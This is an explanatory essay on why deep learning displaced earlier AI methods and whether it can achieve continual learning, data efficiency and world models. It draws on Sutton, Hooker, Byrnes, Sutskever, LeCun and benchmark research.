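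On this task, better techniques removed 61% of the copy's errors, while about seven times as much data removed 34%. Faster hardware didn't directly reduce errors, but it cut the training time from three days on a 1989 workstation to about 90 seconds on a laptop. The improved network took almost four times as long to train as the plain copy, so the 1989 workstation could have trained it in about 12 days. LeCun's group could have built a much better digit reader on the computer it had, if anyone had known the techniques.

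This counts against the simplest version of the slow-progress explanation, in which the ideas were ready and only the hardware was missing. But slow hardware also made the ideas hard to find. A researcher can test 960 variations of the network in a day if each run takes 90 seconds. At three days a run, the same tests would have taken a 1989 workstation nearly eight years.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern describes this as a Catch-22 in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive neural networks on the supercomputers of the time, and the results would have justified the expense. But finding those techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that. The deadlock lasted until hardware was cheap enough that researchers with almost no funding could afford repeated failures.

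After the changes in the table, Karpathy found that further techniques helped little, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer. Many later inventions matter mainly because they keep training stable in much larger networks, so a small digit-reading network can't show their value. The test set also has only 2,007 digits, so a difference of a few errors may be due to chance.

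Karpathy wrote that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level". The network in the 1989 paper already had layers of units and used backpropagation to reduce a measure of error. Karpathy then imagined someone in 2055 looking back at the networks of 2022 and finding them basically the same as their own, only about 10 million times smaller. That would mean the field had converged, but the forecast assumes that the next 33 years will resemble the last 33.

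### Why knowledge won early and computation won late

Slow computers held some methods back more than others. gwern points out that when compute and data are scarce, researchers can get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. Expert rules or hand-designed image features save the program from learning the same things from examples. A more general method has to learn them, so it does worst in small experiments even if it would do best in large ones. Researchers then neglect it, which makes it look even less promising.

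gwern concludes that no alternative history has neural networks triumphing in the 1970s. Even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s, there would have been too little computing power to use it on anything important. Nobody can rerun history to check this. Karpathy's experiment suggests that better ideas could have brought some successes forward, though probably not a system like AlexNet.

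The best-known statement of the general pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if computing power were fixed, because it changes little over a typical project. They improve their programs by adding human knowledge, which is satisfying and helps at first. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, the added knowledge stops helping or gets in the way, and an approach that relies on computation overtakes theirs.

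Sutton's main examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to benefit from more computation without limit.

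*The Bitter Lesson* covers perhaps half of AI's changes in method. It explains well why the field moved on from expert systems and hand-designed image features, since both depended on their designers' knowledge, which doesn't grow as fast as computing power. It fits the other changes less well, because perceptrons, Bayesian networks and support vector machines all learned from data and the field moved on from them too.

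The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which connects Sutton's view with a fashion among newcomers to AI for building learning networks and adding massive computing power instead of designing specialised structures. The contrast between these approaches is less sharp than Sutton's argument requires. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and some built-in invariances. Convolution encodes human knowledge about images, and it survived because it makes networks more computationally efficient.

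Sutton's argument also doesn't guarantee deep learning's future. It supports convergence only on a very broad class of methods, those that make the best use of growing computation, and a different kind of learning or search might eventually do that better than many-layered networks.

### How statistics overtook rules in speech recognition

Speech recognition is the best-documented case of one approach displacing another, and it only partly fits the slow-progress explanation. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell recommended giving speech programs more kinds of knowledge, from the physics of sound to grammar and meaning. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then funded several groups to try this. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by participants Raj Reddy and James Baker, describes the designs that Reddy's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University produced.

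One of these, Hearsay, had many semi-independent modules, each an expert on one level of the problem, which exchanged guesses. Another, Dragon, used a single statistical model for every level. It treated speech as a hidden Markov process, in which the program hears the sounds but has to infer the sequence of states that produced them. Such a system looks for the most probable words:

best word sequence = the W that maximises P(sounds | W) × P(W)

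The first factor is the probability of the recorded sounds if the speaker said W, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W. Researchers can estimate both from recordings and text, without writing rules for them. Linguists objected that natural language is too complex for so simple a model. Reddy, Baker and their co-author reply that the model is an approximation, not a claim about what language is really like, and that the designer can include any relevant history by adding more states.

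The new approach arrived while the field was making progress. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, James and Janet Baker developed Dragon in 1974, and a third system from Reddy's laboratory, Harpy, met DARPA's goal of recognising 1,000 words by the 1976 deadline. Harpy combined a unified model like Dragon's with a faster search that followed only the most promising candidates.

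The decisive test came a decade later. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a contest in which each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first round, in 1987, a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon, according to Koch and Peterson. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won easily. In a survey from around that time, *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, Picone reported "dramatic advances".

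Rule-based systems lost because a rival was improving faster and beat them in direct competition, not because researchers gave up on an exhausted method and looked for another. But slow computers played a part. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's winning system, told Koch and Peterson that hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s and that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The models needed more data and computing power than anyone had at the time.

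Other methods also lost their lead while they were doing well. Statistical dictation programs had an effectively unlimited vocabulary by the late 1990s, and they were commercial products long before deep networks replaced some of their components. Go programs were getting stronger before AlphaGo, and LSTMs were still new to commercial translation when the transformer appeared. The fourth step of the slow-progress explanation is therefore too strong, because an improving method still loses its lead if a rival that people are testing improves faster.

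### Near-ties in the 1990s

Stalled methods do not explain the rise of support vector machines either, since these were often the best choice for the small datasets of the time. Koch and Peterson describe a period when several families of methods were about equally accurate and the leading one changed more than once a decade. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and a more flexible kind of Bayesian model in the 2000s. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, told them that the field was prone to fashions, which depended on a mixture of theory, performance and hype.

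This suggests a better version of the slow-progress explanation. Weak computers and small datasets may have caused shifts by keeping rival methods about equally accurate, without making each one stall. Researchers then choose between methods on other grounds, such as elegance or ease of use, and their preferences change. Deep learning pulled ahead once data and computing power were plentiful, because it gained more from them than its rivals did. On this explanation, there has been no shift since 2012 because deep learning's lead is so large, and shifts could resume if a rival caught up.

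Slow progress can lead to new methods, as in the slow-progress explanation, but new methods can also speed up progress. Hidden Markov models made speech recognition improve faster, AlexNet did the same for computer vision, and new techniques removed more errors than new data did in Karpathy's experiment. AI has advanced quickly since 2012 partly because it changed its method. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that new methods have become unnecessary, since a better one might make it faster still.

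### Hardware lotteries

Lock-in is a less flattering explanation for deep learning's long lead. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the "lost decades" between the invention of backpropagation and the success of deep networks. Ordinary processors were good at complicated sequences of instructions, but they had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which slowed the many simple calculations in a neural network.

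Some engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but without a mass market they were too expensive to keep improving. Thinking Machines, which made the best-known ones, went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out. Graphics chips succeeded because people who played video games had already paid for their development. Hooker illustrates the difference they made with a network that learned to recognise cats, which needed 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

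Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn Lisp or Prolog, which were awkward for programming neural networks. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited these languages.

For the years before 2012, this account and the slow-progress explanation both attribute the delay to hardware, but they differ on what was missing. If the problem was speed, any kind of computer would eventually have been good enough, but if researchers needed the right kind of chip, the delay could have been much shorter or much longer, depending on what the video game industry wanted.

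Since then, the lottery may have begun to favour deep learning. When Hooker was writing, a new generation of chips typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chip makers therefore designed for the matrix multiplications that deep networks rely on. Ideas that need other operations can run badly on these chips. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and other AI accelerators.

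That example shows that unusual ideas are harder to test, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have done better than other designs on better hardware. Capsule networks are also a kind of deep network, so the example is evidence of lock-in to particular designs within deep learning. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

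Other researchers see more room for choice. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, for example by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which helps create a market for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes both a benefit and a risk of the lottery. Concentrating on what runs well today speeds up progress, as it did after AlexNet, but could lead researchers to keep improving transformers and neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

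Deep learning's rivals could use graphics chips too. Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues published a fast way to train support vector machines on them in 2008. In the 1980s, symbolic AI had its own programming languages, its own workstations and most of the textbooks, but this lock-in did not preserve its lead once it stopped producing results. Investment in deep learning is far larger, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

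### Benchmarks and monoculture

Koch and Peterson attribute the lock-in to how AI researchers judge one another's work. They interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and analysed about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Research on neural networks took off in 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level, so those methods' share of the fast-growing field shrank. Deep learning therefore seems to have taken over largely by attracting new research, without the mass departure from older methods that the slow-progress explanation implies.

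The argument starts with the DARPA speech contests, which made accuracy on a shared test the main measure of success. Other standards kept some influence for about 25 years. Many early papers on machine learning plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Tables of final scores later replaced these plots. Enlarging a deep network reliably raised its score, and the safest way for a researcher to publish was to make a small improvement to the current top-scoring method.

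Money reinforced the habit, because only a few companies had the data and computing power that the largest networks needed, and those companies preferred a predictable gain from scale to an uncertain search for something new. Chollet told Koch and Peterson that "you can always squeeze some extra juice out of scale". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, adds that deep networks are so opaque that they are hard to judge except by their scores. Deep learning therefore made researchers depend more on benchmarks, which in turn favoured deep learning.

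Evidence from other sciences fits the claim that a field's standards help determine which method prevails. Méndez Isla and colleagues found that deep learning is concentrated in computer science, while logistic regression remains firmly established in medicine, and they connect the difference to how each field validates its results. A doctor who wants to know how much a risk factor matters may have good reason to prefer logistic regression, even if a deep network predicts slightly better.

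However, benchmarks have also helped outsiders win. On benchmarks, hidden Markov models beat the rules that linguists preferred, and AlexNet beat the features that computer vision researchers preferred. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma that deep learning once carried. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks, including the advantage they give to large companies, but calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

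So benchmarks favor the leading method mainly over challengers whose advantage appears only at large scale or in something no leaderboard measures. A method that scores higher at a size its inventors can test will get attention quickly, as AlexNet did. *Position* (2026) argues that ideas should matter more than scores and that rankings often depend on the test set, so a slightly lower score on one leaderboard may not mean much.

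### What one history can settle

The record since 2012 does little to show which of the four explanations is right. It is only slight evidence against regular turnover, and slow progress, convergence and lock-in all predict that deep learning would stay in the lead. Another ten years of steady improvement without a paradigm shift would still not favor any of those three over the others.

The earlier history is more useful for comparing these explanations. Lock-in doesn't explain why deep learning first won, since researchers' habits, hand-designed features and much of the theory favoured other methods in 2012. Convergence leaves open why researchers dropped the right method twice. The obvious answer is that they couldn't recognise it with the computers they had, so convergence complements the slow-progress explanation more than it competes with it. The near-tie version of the slow-progress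 explanation fits the 1990s, and Sutton's version fits expert systems and computer vision. Neither explains why methods that were still improving lost their lead in speech recognition, Go and translation.

The evidence therefore best supports the claim that neural networks took so long to win because computing was slow. It gives weaker support to a general law that successful methods don't get replaced. Counting speech, vision, Go and translation separately overstates the evidence, because they are closer to one event than to four: all changed within a few years of one another, using the same chips and many of the same ideas.

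The explanations also overlap in how companies behave today. Alexander says that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that improving an AI system once meant designing a better algorithm, but approaches that scale well often keep improving with more data and compute. A company that ignores alternatives because scaling still works is behaving as the slow-progress explanation predicts. If one of those alternatives would have been better, the decision is also an example of lock-in.

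A long stall in deep learning would be the clearest test. If researchers then moved to another method within a few years, that would support the slow-progress explanation. If they seriously tried many alternatives and none did better, convergence would look more likely. Measuring something that present benchmarks neglect would be a quicker test. Nguyen suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. If a good one appeared and a neglected method soon scored highest on it, that would mean researchers had overlooked a real alternative because of lock-in.

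## Can deep learning produce systems that keep learning, and learn from little data?

Critics of deep learning most often cite two weaknesses, its lack of continual learning and its poor data efficiency. People keep learning throughout their working lives, while a language model's weights usually stop changing before release. Children also learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train an LLM.

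### Why released models stop learning

One reason not to keep training a model after release is that new weights need new checks. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that these all apply to one particular set of weights, and argues that losing them is a greater burden than the computing time for further training. One copy of a model also typically serves many customers, so what it learned from one would change the answers the others get.

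There is also a technical reason. Training a network on something new can erase what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A single unit with two inputs can do it. Suppose x₁ is 1 for any bird and x₂ is 1 only for a penguin, and the unit should output 1 for birds that fly and −1 for birds that don't:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The unit learns by the perceptron's rule, which changes each active weight in proportion to the error.

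| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Output for an ordinary bird | Output for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary birds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary birds, then only penguins | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary birds, then both in turn | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

After the first lesson, the unit wrongly outputs 1 for a penguin. The learning rule divides the correction equally between the two active weights, so w₁ falls to 0 and the unit no longer gives the right answer for ordinary birds. Weights of 1 and −2 would give the right answer for both kinds of bird, but the penguin examples alone don't favour those weights over others that fit them equally well.

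Mixing old examples with new ones, known as replay, helps a network learn new material without forgetting the old. Pre-training gets the same benefit by shuffling its text, but a system that learns while in use has to take examples in the order they arrive. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*, Christopher Kanan notes that replay requires storing something about every past task, and that nobody is sure what to store. He also thinks forgetting gets too much attention compared with how past learning could make future learning more efficient.

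Forgetting may be less complete than it looks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes findings that a network often keeps enough information about earlier tasks that researchers can recover its performance on them by retraining only its output layers. The paper distinguishes forgetting from "loss of plasticity", in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning anything new.

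### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton argued in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that LLMs are the wrong starting point. An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas Sutton wants an agent that learns what will happen if it acts. This agent experiences a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can keep checking them and correcting the ones that fail.

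Rewards may be rare, so the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from its present situation. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, adjusts the estimate after every step. In its simplest form:

change in estimate = step size × (reward received + estimate for the new situation − estimate for the old situation)

If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, that increase reinforces the capture immediately, before the game ends.

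Sutton says that an LLM in use has no comparable check. Its weights stay the same whatever a user says next. He connects this with the "big world hypothesis", according to which the world is so much larger than any agent that no training set could cover one employer's clients and habits in advance.

Patel objected that models already change their approach partway through a problem, and that reinforcement learning had given LLMs a goal and brought them to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. He conceded that an LLM could in principle be the starting point for learning from experience. His objection, as in "The Bitter Lesson", was that researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and more scalable methods then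 outperform theirs.

That prediction is based on history, and the record since 2024 counts against it so far, because reasoning models began by imitating human text and then improved through rewards. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but weren't a dead end for civilisation. He expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

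Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the system learns as it goes. In the bird example, a step size near zero for w₁ would protect the first lesson, and the penguin examples would push w₂ to −2 without replay. The system also keeps adding units with random starting weights, because long training uses up the variety a network starts with.

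An algorithm called continual backpropagation does the second of these. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline. The experiment measured whether a network could still learn but not how much it remembered, so it is evidence about plasticity more than forgetting.

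Both parts of the proposed solution would be changes within deep learning. Javed doubts they could be added to an existing LLM, because the step sizes have to develop together with the knowledge, so he would train a new model from scratch. Sutton and Javed would be wrong that new algorithms are needed if an LLM trained in the usual way could keep learning from one person's work for months without losing its older skills.

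### Byrnes's case against imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more narrowly in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. By "real" continual learning, he means the kind done by programs such as AlphaZero, which began with random weights and reached expert play by playing against itself. AlphaZero gained new ways of understanding the game, which Byrnes distinguishes from keeping track of more information.

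Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another network, its teacher, learn the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The transformer learns to predict the teacher's moves, and then its weights are frozen. He expects it to copy moves at the levels of skill it has watched, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies the teacher never used. The teacher improved by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the temporary activity inside a fixed network. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it, but Byrnes thinks a real transformer could not.

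Part of the argument depends on the transformer's structure, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a single pass. A model with 100 layers therefore has at most 100 steps per pass in which to build one idea on another. A model gets around this limit when it writes out a long chain of reasoning, because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer. Byrnes replies that each pass still has to make sense of the whole text afresh, including the model's own notes. He proposes removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail at hard problems that go beyond the books, because a model that doesn't understand matrices can't use its own notes about eigenvectors.

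One respondent countered that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. The respondent also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes says nobody has done the decisive experiment.

The closest evidence comes from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, for the models they tested, nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example translations rather than its grammatical explanations. This fits Byrnes's view that a prompt supplies information more easily than understanding.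 But the models could already translate other languages, so learning Kalamang is a milder test than learning linear algebra.

Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that LLMs had not produced useful new concepts. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has since constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. That result makes it harder to argue that limits on learning from context keep AI from working at the frontier of mathematics. It doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about imitation, because systems of this kind also learn from rewards and can check their work by computer.

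Byrnes's conclusion allows for a solution within deep learning. If a program collected an LLM's experience and repeatedly retrained its weights, he would accept that as continual learning, but he would credit the retraining program rather than imitation. He expects someone eventually to write a proper algorithm for continual learning, perhaps using gradient descent, the error-reducing method behind deep learning. He does not expect today's LLMs to learn continually by training on their own output, and he thinks a closed group of them could not invent useful concepts and store them in their weights. If they did, or if they passed the linear algebra test, he would be wrong.

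### Longer contexts, stored notes and retraining

Many jobs may not require a system that meets Byrnes's standard. The simplest workaround is to put more information in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that 10 million tokens would hold about a year of a teacher's speech. Byrnes replies that no prompt could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, which is true but doesn't show how much a strong model needs to learn in its first year at a company.

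Another workaround is to let an agent save lessons from earlier attempts and retrieve them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests this approach on agents with frozen weights. On 23 of its tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without saved lessons and 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 13 to 19. Written memory can therefore help a lot, particularly with a weaker model, but these agents still failed in most attempts.

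Developers can also retrain models often. The company behind the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users and updates the weights of its code-completion model in batches. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient. Large batches protect old knowledge because no single example can change the weights much. For the same reason, an individual user has little influence and has to "fight with 100,000 other people" to teach the model anything. Successive models can learn from customers this way even if no single model does, but each correction may take several months to absorb, which would be too slow for a new employee.

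### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Researchers have recently tried to update the weights without this delay. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model rewrite a passage as its own study material and then train on it. They used reinforcement learning to reward the rewrites that led to the best answers after training. With the passage no longer in the prompt, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When the team repeated the process with one passage after another, the model's performance on the earlier ones declined.

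Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported a promising remedy later that year. Their model has a layer with a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model a fact, they changed only the slots it used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights and 71% when they used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods. The approach resembles Sutton's idea of protecting settled weights, and adding the memory layer is a modest change within deep learning.

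In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts into a small model, Qwen3-4B, one at a time, without changing its ordinary architecture. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The tests required the model to use the facts as well as recite them. For example, one question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen.

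| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts, after the 20th |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating answers from a copy that had the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, with that copy correcting each word | 27–31% |
| Training on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Unexpectedly, variety seems to have helped because repetition damages what the model learned before. In a separate test, the team taught a model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the later facts raised the share of correct answers about the first one by 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Some of the damage may be reversible, because even when a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability that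 training had produced.

These results support the view that changing the training recipe can reduce forgetting, though 46% is a poor score after only 20 facts. The model was also small, and it isn't clear that a larger one would forget less. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that replays experience from deployment as it updates an LLM's weights, cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more.

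A model can also update its weights without learning anything new. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that a model with 27 billion weights studied its own failures in mathematics and edited itself. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The edit weakened an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space, so the gain may reflect better use of existing knowledge.

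### A child's words and a model's text

The gap in data efficiency is easier to measure. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. Even at the higher rate, a 13-year-old has heard only about 91 million words. The table compares 100 million words with the training text of three LLMs, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

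| Model | Training text | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 225 billion words | 2,250 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | About 1 trillion words | 10,500 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 27 trillion words | 270,000 |

These multiples exaggerate the difference in learning ability. Qwen3's training text includes 119 languages and a lot of computer code, and the model has learned more than any teenager. A fairer test is to measure how much a network can learn from as many words as a child encounters.

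The winning design in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words, although the organisers' tests concentrated on grammar and understanding sentences. The following year's winner, GPT-BERT, was trained on 100 million words and picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time. It scored only about 58% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would score 50%. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn most English grammar, but not the common sense that a child also has.

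The contests have produced few shortcuts to learning from little data. Presenting simple text before difficult text, as parents might, mostly didn't help, and no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models at learning from text and images together. Entries that used more computation tended to do better. In the early contests, designers could run the same text through a network as many times as they liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

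Children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large LLM. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child between the ages of six and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So ordinary deep learning can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. But sight can't fully explain children's efficiency, since blind children learn to talk too.

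Better training methods can also get more from limited text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They used large networks, penalised large weights far more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that the standard approach would need about five times as much text to do as well. By the scaling law that Besiroglu's team fitted, a fivefold gain in efficiency would remove about 45% of the error caused by limited text. That is a substantial improvement, though far short of the efficiency children seem to achieve.

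### Sutskever on generalisation, and the reply from evolution

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, considers this a symptom of a more basic problem. In a November 2025 interview, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks today's models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expects a student who also does well, but after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career. He also argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no teacher scoring every movement, because people have a robust sense of how well they are doing, which he compares to a value function.

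Sutskever's evidence from software is now dated. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when someone complains about the second. Genewein and colleagues write that AI has since moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. But Sutskever's main complaint is that models need too much training, and greater reliability after more training does not show that they now need less.

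One reply is that evolution did much of a person's training in advance. Pre-training would then correspond to evolution as well as childhood, and a fair comparison would start with a model that has already been pre-trained. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He suspects that people "might have just better machine learning, period", because they learn these newer skills well too.

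The size of the human genome partly supports him. Its roughly 3.1 billion letters carry two bits each, or about 775 megabytes in total, while Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is too small to hold a trained network of that size, but it could hold a plan for wiring the brain, some basic drives and a good learning rule. If the learning rule matters most, evolution explains where people's advantage came from but not how to give it to a machine.

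Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them publicly. He told Patel that there is "nothing deep learning can't do", so he presumably expects a change within deep learning, or possibly only a new recipe. He allows that progress could be harder if human neurons do more computation than people think. A model trained by existing methods would be evidence against his view that a principle is missing if it learned unfamiliar skills from about as much practice as a person needs.

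AI might also reach AGI without learning as efficiently as people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could overcome a shortage of good data by having agents generate their own, in simulations and in the real world. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", because people have to decide which data is worth generating and any simulation leaves out most of the world. They would welcome having agents generate data in the real world, since they want to build agents that gather their own experience.

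Data inefficiency matters more in some kinds of work than in others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can generate and check millions of practice problems, so an inefficient learner mainly needs more computing power. But a new employee's first month with a difficult client happens only once. To match that employee, an AI system would have to learn from a few conversations and still remember them months later, which requires both data efficiency and continual learning.

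## Does AGI need world models or symbolic reasoning that language models lack?

Even a system that learns quickly and forgets nothing could learn the wrong kind of thing. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a proper model of how the physical world behaves, while Gary Marcus thinks they lack explicit rules that hold reliably outside their training data. LeCun's remedy would still be a form of deep learning, but Marcus's could go beyond it.

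### LeCun's case against predicting text and pixels

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, which lets them try out actions mentally before taking them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed that a similar model, learned by a machine, could let it reason, plan and learn as efficiently as people and animals do. He doubts that machines can learn such a model from text. Text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching objects fall, roll and break, because people rarely need to write it down. In July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

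LeCun has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. Suppose every token an LLM writes has a small, independent chance e of taking the answer off course, and the answer can never recover. Then:

chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, the chance is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models often write chains that long and still reach the right answer, so the assumptions must be wrong. These models can go back and correct a mistake, which the formula rules out.

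LeCun also objects to teaching a network about the physical world by training it to predict the pixels of a video. An LLM can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no program could list every possible next frame of a video. A network that has to output one frame therefore tends to average the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to roll a metre left or a metre right, the guess with the lowest average squared error is that it stays in the middle, which is certain to be wrong. In video, this averaging produces blurry frames.

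Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future in full. They still have to fill in many details that nobody could predict and a planner doesn't need. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, gives the examples of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network produces to describe its input. A JEPA predicts the encoding of whatever is missing, instead of the missing pixels themselves. V-JEPA 2 trains on video as follows:

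1. The computer takes a clip and removes some patches from it.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining patches into encodings.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes these encodings and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the encodings of the missing patches.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to produce the target encodings.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predictions and the targets.

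Because the error depends only on encodings, training tends to remove details that can't be predicted, such as the flutter of a leaf. It could also remove all other information, because if the encoder produced the same encoding for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the error would be zero. Researchers call this collapse.

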